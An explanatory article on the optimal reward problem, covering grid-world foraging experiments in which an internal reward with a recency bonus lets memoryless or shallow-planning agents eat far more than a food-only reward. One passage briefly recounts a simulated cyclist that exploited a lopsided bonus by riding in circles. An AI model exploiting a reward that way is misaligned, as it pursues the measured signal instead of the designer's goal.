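# Foraging-world experiments in which a searched internal reward beats the designer's reward for agents without memory

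## The designer's reward and the agent's reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns how to behave from a numerical signal, the reward, that it receives as it acts. Designers normally make the reward a direct measure of what they want. From 2009 onwards, researchers at the universities of Michigan and Massachusetts tested this practice in small simulated worlds where an artificial animal searches for food. They found that an animal rewarded only for eating can eat less than the same animal rewarded partly for something else. Singh, Lewis and colleagues report in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that in one of these worlds, the animal ate about one worm in a lifetime of 10,000 steps when rewarded only for food, and about 409 when also rewarded for doing things it had not done recently.

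### How the foragers learn and plan

An agent is a program that acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step it receives an observation from its sensors and picks an action. In a foraging world, the observation might be the agent's own square and whether food lies there, and the actions are eating and moving in the four compass directions. The history is the record of all observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. A reward function assigns a number to what has just happened, for instance 1 when the agent has eaten a worm and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to find a policy that collects as much of this reward as possible.

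An agent usually gives less weight to later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Most of the foraging agents use γ = 0.99, so a worm ten steps away is worth 0.90 of a worm now, and a worm a hundred steps away is worth 0.37. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, stress that only the agent discounts rewards. The designer counts every worm equally, no matter when in the agent's life it is eaten. So even in the conventional set-up, the agent maximises something slightly different from what the designer measures.

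Most of the agents use Q-values. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. The hard part is getting accurate estimates, because an agent that has them can behave well just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Q-learning gets them by trial and error. The agent starts with a table of values at or near zero. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it revises one entry:

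Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The term in square brackets is a new estimate, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards it. If α = 0.1 and every entry starts at zero, the first worm raises the entry for eating on that square to 0.1. The next time the agent steps onto the square, the entry for that step rises by 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. Value spreads back from the food one step at a time, so a Q-learner needs many visits before it heads for a worm from far away. It also takes a random action with some small probability ε, so that it keeps exploring. Q-learning converges on the best policy if the agent can observe the full state and has long enough to learn.

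The other common type of forager builds a model of its world and plans with it. (Textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) call this approach model-based, and Q-learning model-free.) The model comes from counting. If the agent has moved east from a square ten times and reached the next square nine times, it puts the probability of that result at 0.9. If it has never tried an action in some state, the planners in the worm experiments assume that the action changes nothing. The agent then works out Q-values by looking ahead in the model:

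Q_d(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_b Q_{d−1}(s′, b), with Q_0 = 0

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the estimated probability of reaching s′, and d is the planning depth, the number of future steps the agent looks ahead. At depth 1 only the immediate reward matters. Repeating the calculation until the values stop changing amounts to planning with no depth limit. The agent takes the best action, breaking ties at random, then updates its counts and plans again. Nothing in this procedure makes it try an action just to learn from it.

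### When the observation leaves something out

In these formulas, s is the state, a description of the situation so complete that also knowing the past would not improve any prediction of the future. Often an agent's current observation leaves out facts that affect what happens next. This is called partial observability.

Suppose a forager starts in the middle of a passage three squares long, with food equally likely to be at either end. It senses only the square it is on, and its only real choice is whether to go left or right from the middle. If it goes left, finds nothing and comes back, it has the same observation as at the start, even though the food must be on the right. If its policy depends only on the observation and picks left in the middle, it will keep going left forever. Choosing left or right at random, with equal odds, finds the food in two trips on average, compared with one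 and a half for a forager that remembers where it has looked.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a survey of learning with several agents, makes the general point that when two states look the same, an agent that selects actions from its observations may behave the same way in both, even if the best actions differ. Giving it the optimal policy would not help, because it cannot tell which state it is in. The usual remedy is a belief-state agent, which keeps a probability for each possible hidden state and plans with those probabilities. In the passage, it would start with a probability of one half for each end and, after finding the left end empty, assign all the probability to the right. Sorg (2011) notes in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that there are often far more possible beliefs than states, so planning with beliefs takes much more computation.

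A memoryless agent avoids that burden by treating the current observation as if it were the full state, both when it chooses an action and when it builds its model. The name is a little misleading, because the agent keeps its counts and so learns from its whole life, but it has no record of where it has just been. Over many meals in the passage, it would learn that the left end holds food some fraction of the time, and its model would still predict food there with that same probability one step after the agent had looked and found nothing.

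Agents like this are still common. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) describes the widespread practice of running Q-learning on a summary of the history as if it were the full state. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a formal model of a world with hidden states.) *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) develops ways to train memoryless policies. One use is robotics, where a simulator can supply the full state during training but the deployed robot has only its sensors.

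### Judging and guiding

In the conventional set-up, the designer uses a reward function to judge how well the agent has done, and the agent uses the same function, in formulas like those above, to decide what to do. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls these two uses evaluation and guidance. The mathematics doesn't require the same function for both.

Sorg gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win. A reward for winning arrives only once per game, which gives the program very little to learn from. Adding a reward for capturing the opponent's queen may help, even though the designer cares only about winning. The designer reward is the reward for winning, and the internal reward, which the agent maximises, combines the two. The papers also call the designer reward "objective" or "fitness-based", or "confounded" when the agent uses it as its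 own. In a foraging world, the designer reward counts food eaten, and an internal reward identical to it is a food-only reward.

The environment rarely contains a critic that gives the agent its reward, although textbook diagrams show one there. Somebody has to write the code that turns sensor readings into reward. Sorg concludes that this code is part of the agent, so the designer can choose it just as they can choose the agent's planning depth.

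The idea of searching for a good internal reward came from thinking about evolution. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that inherited two neural networks, one that chose actions and one that evaluated the creature's situation. Evolution set the starting weights of both, so it shaped how the creatures first behaved and what they learned to seek. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto generalized this idea into a definition of the best reward function. They treated evolution as the designer, with a fitness function that scores a whole lifetime and a range of environments in which an animal might be born. The best reward function gives the highest expected fitness across those environments when an animal born with it learns from it for a lifetime. Ackley and Littman had evolved the creatures'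 evaluations of situations directly, although animals largely learn theirs. Singh, Lewis and Barto instead searched for the inborn reward and left the evaluations to learning.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had made a similar argument about human desires in 2006. They argued that a creature would do best by caring only about its number of descendants if it understood cause and effect perfectly, but that without this understanding it does better if it also cares about things like food and sex. The same reasoning applies to a fear of snakes that persists even after someone is told that a particular snake is harmless, because people are poor at telling snakes apart and testing whether one is dangerous can be fatal.

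### The optimal reward problem

Sorg restated the evolutionary definition for a human designer with one agent and one environment. Nothing is lost by this, since a range of environments amounts to a single environment that begins with a random draw. The optimal reward problem is to find

R* = arg max over R ∈ 𝓡 of E[ U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

In the formula, G is the agent with everything fixed, including its memory and planning depth, except its reward function. G(R) is that agent with internal reward R. M is the environment, M⟨G(R)⟩ is the probability distribution over the histories the agent could have in M, and h is one of those histories. U(h) is the designer return, which is the designer reward added up or averaged over h. For a forager, this could be the number of worms eaten. E averages this return over all possible histories. 𝓡 is the search set, meaning the internal rewards the designer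 will consider, and "arg max" picks out the member of 𝓡 with the highest average return.

For each candidate reward, the researchers simulate many lifetimes of a forager that uses it and score the reward by the average amount of food eaten. The internal reward appears only inside G, so the amount the agent collects does not affect the score.

R* has the highest expected designer return of any reward in the search set, so if the set includes the designer reward, R* does at least as well as the designer reward. This is true however the agent works. Sorg points out that it holds even when the agent discounts future reward and the designer does not.

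For an agent with no relevant limits, "at least as well" means exactly as well, as Bratman and colleagues note, because such an agent already gets the most designer reward possible. A different internal reward can help only a bounded agent, whose memory, planning depth, model, learning method or lifetime keeps it from the best achievable behaviour. Even then, the benefit isn't obvious because, as Sorg himself notes, an agent that is bad at maximising the designer reward will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too.

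The passage with food at one end shows why this need not stop the forager from finding food. Suppose the forager always takes the move with the highest immediate reward, and gets a small bonus for any move it has not made recently from its present square. After it goes left and finds nothing, the move to the right carries the larger bonus, so it goes right. It finds the food in one and a half trips on average, the same as a forager with a memory. Its policy has no memory because the record of recent moves is in the reward function. The designer cares only that pursuing the bonuses leads the forager to the food, not how well it collects them.

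Potential-based shaping, an older and better-known method of altering rewards, could not achieve this. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which additions to a reward function leave the optimal policy unchanged. These additions, called shaping rewards, can speed up learning, but preserving the optimal policy is of limited use to an agent that can never reach it. Singh and colleagues argue that an agent that cannot sense the food's location needs a lasting change in its behaviour, which shaping rewards cannot supply.

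The guarantee applies only to R*, not to any reward that looks sensible. Sorg recounts how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a small bonus for riding towards its goal but no matching penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) makes the general point that rewarding a means to an end can speed up learning but can also lead the agent away from the end. The guarantee also does not carry over to a different agent or a different world, because R* depends on both.

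The searches for R* test a finite number of candidates on a finite number of simulated lives, so the winner is only approximately the best, and with noisy enough scores it could in principle be worse than the designer's reward. Searching also takes computation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that the 2009 work left open how best to find R* and relied on exhaustive search, which in one experiment meant trying 54,000 reward functions. Bratman and colleagues therefore use "weak mitigation" for cases where a better internal reward exists, ignoring the computation needed to find it. Their stricter test, "strong mitigation", asks whether a designer with a fixed amount of computation does better by using some of it on the search.

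Even weak mitigation has to be shown case by case, because the inequality allows a gain of zero and does not give the size of any gain. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjectured that there would be an improvement for many environments and many kinds of bounded agent. They tested this mainly on agents foraging for worms.

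## The hidden worm: a forager that cannot remember where it has looked

The main test takes place on a grid of nine squares. Singh et al. and Sorg et al. both reported it in 2010, with the same world, agent and best reward, but the agents live for 10,000 steps in Singh et al. and 200,000 in Sorg et al.

Walls divide the grid into three horizontal dead-end corridors, each three squares long. The corridors connect only through the left-hand column, so the agent has to return there to change corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent can move in the four compass directions or eat, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. After the agent eats the worm, it is satiated for one step, and a new worm immediately appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, with equal odds.

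The agent observes its row, its column, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm on its own square. It cannot see a worm anywhere else, so the world is partially observable. Any end that the agent has visited since its last meal must be empty, but the agent cannot tell from its current observation which ends those are. Sorg and colleagues also ran a version with the worm in view, to study planning depth.

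The agent is memoryless and keeps no record of where it has just been. It builds its model by counting and plans with no depth limit, so more foresight would not help it.

### The candidate rewards and the results

Every internal reward in the search set has the form

R(s, a) = βF φF(s) + βc φc(s, a, h)

Here φF is 1 when the agent is satiated and 0 otherwise, and h is the history. The inverse-recency feature φc is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. It is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two, 0.9 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred. The weights βF and βc set how much each feature counts. Setting βF to 1 and βc to 0 gives the food-only reward.

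Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any of the agent's choices, so only their signs and their ratio matter. The researchers therefore searched only the unit circle, where βF² + βc² = 1, and sampled it more finely where that seemed useful. They separately tested the case where both weights are zero, in which all actions tie and the agent acts at random. The best weights they found were 0.147 for food and 0.989 for recency, a ratio of nearly one to seven.

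Each figure below is an average over 200 simulated lives.

| Agent | Worms in 10,000 steps (Singh and colleagues) | Worms per step over 200,000 steps (Sorg and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food-only reward (1, 0) | 1.086 | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions (0, 0) | 60.51 | 0.0060 |
| Best reward found (0.147, 0.989) | 408.70 | 0.0745 |
| Belief-state agent | not tested | 0.1153 |

The food-only agent did far worse than an agent choosing its actions at random. Its rate in the longer test works out to 1.7 worms in 200,000 steps, so it ate less than one extra worm by living twenty times as long.

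### How the food-only forager gets stuck

At first the agent has no counts, so no plan leads to food, and it wanders at random until it happens to land on the worm and eat it.

Suppose the agent eats its first worm at the end of the top corridor, on its first visit to that square. Its model now contains one route to food, which is to go to the middle of the top corridor, step right and eat. It has taken that step once and found a worm, so it estimates the probability of finding one there at 1. It then makes a few random moves, because it has never stood on this square without a worm, and ends up back in the middle of the corridor. It follows the plan and steps right, but the square is empty, so the estimate falls to 1/2. The best plan is still to step left and then right again, since no other route in the model leads to food. After the next failure the estimate is 1/3, and after a hundred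 failures it is 1/101.

The estimate never reaches zero, whereas the estimates for the other two ends are already zero because the agent either found those ends empty before its first meal or has never been to them. So the agent keeps stepping in and out of the one end where the worm cannot be. The new worm will stay at one of the other ends until the agent eats it, which never happens. Sorg observes that the food-only agent tends to get stuck retrying a single location, and Singh and colleagues say that its model "hallucinates" food.

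Changing the size of the food reward would not help. Singh and colleagues point out that this planner behaves the same way under any reward that gives satiated states one value and all other states a lower one.

More data would not help much either, because the chance of finding a worm at a given end depends on how the agent has been moving. A forager that visits the three ends in rotation finds a worm on two visits out of three, while one that goes straight back to the end where it has just eaten never finds one. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) makes the general point that in a partially observable world, the values Q-learning ends up with depend on how the agent behaves while learning, because that behaviour affects which hidden state the agent is likely to be in when it makes a given observation.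 In a fully observable world, Q-learning ends up with the same values however the agent behaves, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

### Why random actions do better

The random agent chooses among its five actions with equal probability, so it spends most of its steps walking into walls or trying to eat where there is no worm. Given the grid's geometry, it should eat one worm every 165 steps on average, or 60.6 in 10,000 steps. The measured figure was 60.5, which is still 56 times the food-only agent's total.

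It does better because it cannot get stuck. In the middle square of a corridor, an agent with a fixed rule for each observation always goes right, always goes left, or never leaves the square. If it always goes right, it can never get out of the corridor, and if it always goes left, it can never reach the end. Even with the best rule, such a forager would eat at most two worms in its life, one at the end where it started and one in the corridor where it got trapped.

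Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed how general this is with a world of two states that look identical. In each state, one of two actions is right, and that action is wrong in the other state. The right action earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one earns −R and leaves the agent where it is. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that could tell the states apart would collect a discounted total of 100. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action gets 1 at best on its first step and then loses 1 on every later step, for a total of −98. If it tosses a coin at each step, its expected total is 0. Raising R widens, without limit, both the coin-tosser's lead over the fixed rule and its shortfall from the fully informed agent.

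Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the problems grow. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that many partially observable worlds have good memoryless policies, but that standard methods such as Q-learning often perform poorly in these worlds because they treat the observation as the full state.

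The worm world is small enough to work out the best memoryless policy by hand. Under this policy, the agent eats whenever there is a worm on its square and otherwise steps to a neighbouring open square at random, with equal odds. Eight openings connect the nine squares without forming loops, so a random walker's round trip between two squares d moves apart takes 2 × 8 × d moves on average. Neighbouring ends are 5 moves apart and the outer ends 6, so the round trips average 80 and 96 moves. The six possible one-way journeys between ends therefore average (80 + 80 + 96)/6, or 42⅔ moves, and eating takes one more step. This policy therefore yields 0.0229 worms per step, or 229 in 10,000 steps. Favouring some directions cannot improve on this, because every opening lies on the route between exactly two of the three pairs of ends, so a bias that shortens some journeys lengthens others by at least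 as much.

So no policy based only on the current observation could average more than 229 worms, but the agent with the best internal reward ate 409.

### How the recency bonus gets it out

The same forager, now with the best reward, has just eaten its first meal at the top end and steps left to the middle of the corridor. Its model still predicts a worm on the right. But the forager last stepped right from this square three steps ago, so the recency bonus for doing it again is 0.989 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.66, while an action it has not taken for a long time carries a bonus of nearly 0.99. Going back would therefore lose it about 0.33, and a meal is worth only 0.147, so that single step would not be worthwhile even if the model predicted the worm with certainty.

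The same sum gives a rough threshold, since the lost bonus, 0.989/c, is more than the value of a meal whenever c is 6 or less. If the recency weight were much smaller, the false prediction of food would outweigh the lost bonus and the agent would go back. Sorg explains that the weight is large because the term has to both make the agent explore and outweigh a model that keeps predicting food nearby.

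These sums compare single steps, but the agent plans with discounted totals, so the threshold isn't exact. Planning strengthens the effect in one respect, because each plan treats the bonuses as fixed even though they change after every real step, as Sorg explains. A plan to go in and out of the same end repeatedly therefore receives the low bonus each time.

Once the agent has left a corridor, it moves on to another, because it has stepped into the first one more recently than the others. Singh and colleagues liken this to depth-first search, a standard procedure in computing that follows one branch to its end before backing up to try the next. The feature would work even better in the world with two identical-looking states. An agent rewarded only for inverse recency would alternate between the two actions there, because the one it had just taken would always earn the smaller bonus. At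 worst it would lose 1 on the first step and gain 1 on every later step, for a total of 98 out of a possible 100.

The forager still needs some reward for eating, because the recency bonus treats eating like any other action. Without the food term, an agent standing on a worm would take whichever action it had gone longest without taking there, which might be walking into the wall instead of eating. The agent cannot eat twice at the same end in fewer than 12 steps, since it has to eat somewhere else in between. Its bonus for eating is therefore at most 0.989/12, or about 0.08, below the maximum, and the 0.147 reward for the meal more than makes up for that. The food weight is still small enough that a false prediction of a worm does not hold the agent back.

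The bonus also needs to keep coming back. The food keeps moving to places the agent cannot see, so the agent should never stop exploring. Most exploration bonuses fade with experience, because they are meant to help an agent learn its world and then stop exploring. Sorg and colleagues contrast their foragers with an agent built by Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng in 2009, whose bonus for an action shrinks each time the agent tries it.

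The idea of rewarding an agent for neglected actions predates the two 2010 papers. Both built on a line of work that includes *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990), which studied agents that learn a model of a changing environment and plan with it. According to Sorg, Richard Sutton gave one of these agents, whose model assumed that the world never changes, a bonus for actions it had not taken recently, so that it would discover where its world had changed. The forager is in a similar position. The layout and rules of its world are fixed, but the worm's hidden moves look like changes to an agent that treats its observation as the full state.

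The researchers say they put the inverse-recency feature into the search set because they expected it to produce systematic exploration. The search therefore deserves credit only for finding that the feature's weight should be positive and nearly seven times the weight on food.

### How close the forager comes to the best possible

The belief-state agent shows how much food can be found. It learns a model that tracks which ends the agent has visited since its last meal, and it accounts for how its beliefs will change as it looks around.

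Its rate follows from the distances. After a meal at the top end, the next worm is equally likely to be at the middle or bottom end. The agent should try the middle first because it is closer. The journey takes 5 moves if the worm is there and 10 if it is not, an average of 7.5. The average is also 7.5 after a meal at the bottom end. After a meal at the middle end, the agent needs 5 moves if its first guess is right and 5 + 6 = 11 if it is wrong, an average of 8. In the long run, a third of the meals are at each end, so the average journey is 23/3 moves. Eating adds one step, which makes 26/3 steps per worm, or 0.1154 worms per step. Sorg and colleagues measured 0.1153, so their belief-state agent was practically optimal.

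The best internal reward reached 0.0745 worms per step, about 65% of the ideal rate. That is 13.4 steps per worm, compared with an ideal of 8.7. Searching the ends in a poor order explains little of this gap, since a forager that visited the three ends in rotation without wasting a move would need 9 steps per worm. The agent must therefore be returning to ends too early or spending steps on useless actions. Its reward encourages useless actions because the bonus applies to every action in every state, including walking into a wall that it has not walked into for a while.

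The 65% comes from the longer test. In the shorter test, an agent with the same reward ate 408.70 worms in 10,000 steps, or 0.041 per step, little more than half the rate in the other paper. Neither paper mentions the difference. The random agents in the two papers ate at the same rate, so the worlds seem to be the same.

A slow start could account for it. If the average agent ate nothing for about its first 4,600 steps and then one worm every 13 steps, that would match both figures. The error margins give this some support. Singh and colleagues report 408.70 ± 13.685 and label the second number a standard deviation across lives. The label looks wrong, because they also report 1.086 ± 0.037 for the food-only agent, and whole numbers of worms that average 1.086 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.28. If the ± figures are instead margins of error on the average, individual lives under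 the best reward differed by around a hundred worms or more. Luck in where the worms appear should mostly even out over hundreds of meals, so some agents probably started eating regularly much later than others. It is hard to see why, though, in a world with only 15 distinct observations and five actions. Neither paper plots this agent's intake over its lifetime, so the slow start remains unconfirmed.

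The main result holds at either rate. The agent with the best reward eats several times as much as the random agent and hundreds of times as much as the food-only agent.

### Why potential-based shaping could not do this

Potential-based shaping adds to a reward without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is a number for each state, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

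F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and the step back brings a penalty of about the same size. The simulated cyclist who rode in circles had no such penalty. Over a whole life the terms cancel, because the agent gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount, equally discounted, when it leaves. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

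That guarantee makes shaping useless to the food-only forager. In any state s, shaping lowers every action's Q-value by the same Φ(s), so the order of the actions does not change. This is true for any transition probabilities, including the false ones in the forager's model. Whatever potentials the designer chose, an agent planning with no depth limit would still go back to the empty end.

Shaping can affect agents that learn their Q-values by trial and error, but only temporarily. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for such agents, shaping is equivalent to starting the Q-values at numbers other than zero. Experience gradually overwrites those starting values, so shaping doesn't give the forager the lasting change it needs.

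Unlike shaping terms, the recency bonuses do not cancel. A forager that goes round all three corridors collects bonuses the whole way, so it keeps going round. The cyclist also earned reward by circling, but its circles led nowhere near the goal, whereas the forager's circuit passes every place where a worm can be.

### Whether the forager really has no memory

This forager arguably does have a memory, which the researchers have just put in the reward. Computing the inverse-recency feature requires a record of when the agent last took each action in each state. No policy based only on the current observation can average more than 0.0229 worms per step in this world, but the agent with the best reward ate 0.041 or 0.0745 worms per step. The agent's counts also carry information about its past, but the food-only agent has the same kind of counts and nearly starves, so the difference must come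 from the record of recent actions.

Singh and colleagues place this record in what they call the agent's internal environment. On this view, which they take from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, the learning agent is only the part of the animal that makes decisions, and the rest of the animal belongs to the agent's environment. A hungry animal's decisions depend on signals from its own body as well as on what it sees, and those signals can reflect its past. Sorg calls the whole the "agent organism", and in these terms the organism has a memory but its decision-maker does not.

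Redrawing the boundary does not by itself answer the objection, since one could call any memory part of the internal environment. A better answer is that putting the record in the reward reduces the planner's computation. If the record were part of the state, the planner would have to consider how each move would change it, and the number of states would grow. In the reward, the record changes only the numbers attached to existing observations and actions, so the planner's model stays the same size. The reduction is small in this world, because after the first meal only six beliefs about the worm's location ever arise (three in which two ends remain possible, and three in which only one does). It would matter more in larger worlds. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) similarly suggests that exploration bonuses in general can make up for part of what an agent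 cannot observe.

The comparison with the belief-state agent shows how much food a forager with a suitable memory and full planning can get, and therefore how much of the loss the internal reward recovers, but not whether the reward is a good place to keep a record. Testing that would require giving the food-only agent a small memory as part of its observation and measuring how much it ate. Neither 2010 paper does this, though Sorg later tested rewards that keep no history. Even a forager that remembered only which end it had visited last could visit the ends in rotation and eat 0.111 worms per step, well above the 0.0745 achieved with the best internal reward.

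A learning agent might not discover that policy. *The act of remembering* (2020), which studies agents that store past observations and actions in a memory they can read, describes a small task that an agent can solve perfectly by storing a single observation and action. One kind of learner still settles on a worse policy, because a large penalty during exploration lowers its estimate of the value of an action it needs, and it stops taking that action.

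More recently, Malegaonkar and Patil (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, combined exploration bonuses with several kinds of neural-network memory in three environments. They concluded that bonuses and memory are "complements, not substitutes", because a bonus leads the agent to useful information but only a memory lets it use that information later. In the worm world, however, a bonus does substitute for a memory in the decision-maker, probably because the forager doesn't need to use what it finds later. It eats the worm where it finds it and needs to remember only where it has already looked, which is roughly what the recency bonus records. If it had to find a key in one corridor and use it in another, a reward for neglected actions might lead it to the key, but it could not learn from that reward which door the key opened.

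## The visible worm: how the benefit changes with planning depth

The hidden-worm forager had no limit on its planning depth but could not see the worm. Sorg and colleagues reversed this in a companion experiment in the same corridors. The agent always saw the worm, so it observed the full state, and its learned model became correct with experience. Its only lasting limit was its planning depth. The researchers could raise that depth one step at a time and see how the benefit of a better reward changed.

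### How far ahead the forager needs to look

An agent with planning depth d adds up d rewards, starting with the one for its current state and action. At depth 0 it adds up no rewards, so all actions tie and it acts at random. At depth 1 it compares only immediate rewards.

The longest journey to a worm takes six moves, between the top and bottom ends, and the agent eats on the seventh step. The food reward comes one step later because the agent earns it in the satiated state that follows the meal. This makes it the eighth reward in the sum, so an agent with depth 8 can foresee it from anywhere. In general, an agent with depth d can foresee it from up to d − 2 moves away. Sorg later used a version of the world in which eating itself earns the reward, so a depth of 7 is enough there.

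Within that range, a food-only agent goes straight to the worm because future rewards are discounted. Sorg explains that discounting encourages a limited planner to collect a reward promptly instead of waiting until the end of its planning horizon. When the worm is out of range, every plan is worth the same, so the agent moves at random until the worm comes into range.

The researchers plotted their results without printing the numbers, but the food-only agent's long-run rate can be calculated from the layout of the squares. An agent that stands next to an opening and chooses at random among its five actions takes 5n steps on average to get through, where n is the number of squares on its side of the opening. For the opening into the worm's square, n is eight, so getting through takes 40 steps on average. An agent that can foresee the meal from one move away needs only one step. Each further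 step of planning depth also reduces the time to get through the next opening back to one step.

| Planning depth | Foresees the meal from | Steps per worm, food-only reward | Worms per step | Most that a better reward could add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | nowhere | 165 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 1 | nowhere | 165 | 0.006 | 0.152 |
| 2 | the worm's square | 121 | 0.008 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 1 move away | 82 | 0.012 | 0.146 |
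| 4 | 2 moves away | 48 | 0.021 | 0.137 |
| 5 | 3 moves away | 24 | 0.042 | 0.116 |
| 6 | 4 moves away | 13.3 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 5 moves away | 7.7 | 0.130 | 0.027 |
| 8 or more | anywhere | 6.3 | 0.158 | 0 |

These rates are calculated, not measured. The last row gives the best possible rate, since the average journey between meals is 5⅓ moves and eating takes one more step.

### What a better reward added

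The candidate rewards were the same as for the hidden worm. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched separately for the best weights, scoring each candidate by how many worms the agent ate in 10,000 steps. They then tested the best candidate and the food-only reward for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

The best reward found did at least as well as the food-only reward at every depth. It made no difference at depth 0, where the agent never uses its reward, or at depths 8 and 9, where the food-only agent already behaves optimally. The researchers report large gains at the depths in between. At some depths, the agent with the best reward ate as much as a food-only agent that looked two steps further ahead, or more.

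The scale on Sorg's plot of the gain ends at 0.07 worms per step, so even the largest gain was less than half the ideal rate of 0.158. To match two extra steps of planning, an agent would need a gain of about 0.054 at depth 4, 0.089 at depth 5 and 0.083 at depth 6. The last two figures are above the top of the scale, so the agents that matched two extra steps were probably looking no more than four steps ahead.

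The recency bonus helps because it gives the agent something to plan for when the worm is beyond its planning depth. The agent then searches systematically, as the hidden-worm forager did, instead of wandering at random.

At depth 1, however, this search set should give no long-run gain. The food term is the same for all five actions, since it depends only on whether the agent is satiated now. With a positive recency weight, the agent takes whichever action it has gone longest without taking in that state, so it rotates through the five actions. In the long run it takes each action equally often in each state, as a random agent does. It must therefore also visit each state as often as the random agent, and both eat one worm every 165 steps. A negative weight is worse, because the agent keeps repeating the last action it took in each state.

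The agent needs some planning depth to use the recency bonus well, because it has to look past its current square to find neglected actions elsewhere. But greater depth also improves the food-only agent, which leaves less to gain. At depth 7, even a perfect reward could add only 0.027 worms per step.

The search could have missed better weights, as Sorg acknowledges. It also selected weights using lives a twentieth as long as those in the final test. The measured gains show that better rewards exist at these depths, but the best possible gain at each depth could be larger than measured, and the true peak could be at a different depth.

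### Comparing bounded and unbounded agents

Sorg and colleagues place this result in a more general comparison that builds on bounded optimality, an idea Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A bounded-optimal agent is the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. Sorg and colleagues treat the reward as a separate part of the program, which gives six kinds of agent.

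| Reward | One given design | Best design within the limits | Best design without limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designer reward | Conventional agent | Best bounded agent | Best unbounded agent |
| Best internal reward | Same design with its best reward | Best bounded combination of design and reward | Best unbounded combination of design and reward |

"Design" here means everything except the reward, such as the planning depth or the learning rate. Every agent is judged by the designer reward it earns. Moving right or down in the table can never lower that score, provided that the given design is within the limits and the designer reward is in the search set. This is provable because each move enlarges the search set and keeps the previous winner in it.

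The two agents in the right-hand column must also tie. Without limits, the designer can choose any rule that turns histories into actions, including the best one, so changing the reward cannot improve on it. The 2010 paper presents this as a conjecture but apparently names the wrong pair, comparing the best bounded combination with the best unbounded one. The reason it gives, that an unbounded agent can already maximise the designer reward, supports a tie between the two unbounded agents. Sorg's 2011 dissertation correctly compares those two and states the tie as a fact.

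Sorg and colleagues' central conjecture is that in many environments, the best bounded combination does strictly better than the best bounded agent with the designer reward. If so, a better reward would close part of the gap between the bounded agent and the unbounded one. The ordering alone doesn't prove a strict improvement, because it allows a tie, and in the corridors the two tie from depth 8 onwards.

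Finding the best design within realistic limits is usually intractable, so the 2010 experiments instead compare the two agents in the left-hand column. The dissertation removes that column because a single given design is a limited set with one member. This leaves four kinds of agent.

For planning depth, the comparison is stronger than that argument implies. The calculated rates never fall as depth increases, so the best food-only planner a designer can run is the deepest one available. An agent that beats the food-only agent at depth d therefore also beats every shallower food-only planner of the same kind. At depth 4, for example, a reward worth exactly two extra steps would raise the rate from 0.021 to 0.075, closing about 40% of the gap to the unbounded agent.

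### Whether the benefit always peaks in the middle

Sorg and colleagues suggest that the same pattern might hold for other limits and environments. The benefit would be greatest at some intermediate level of limitation and approach zero as the agent becomes either unbounded or "degenerate (perhaps random)".

Part of this prediction is true by definition. An agent that already earns the most designer reward possible cannot gain from another reward, and neither can an agent that ignores its reward, so any benefit must be greatest somewhere between the two. The prediction is informative only if it means that the benefit will be small whenever a limit is severe, and that is doubtful.

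The hidden-worm experiment is one reason to doubt that the benefit of a better reward is always close to zero when an agent's limit is most severe. That forager's decision-maker has no memory of where it has been, which is the most severe memory limit, yet a better reward raised its rate from almost zero to 0.0745 worms per step. Unlike an agent with planning depth 0, an agent without memory can still follow a reward. Nobody varied the forager's memory step by step, so it is not known whether the gain would be larger with a little memory.

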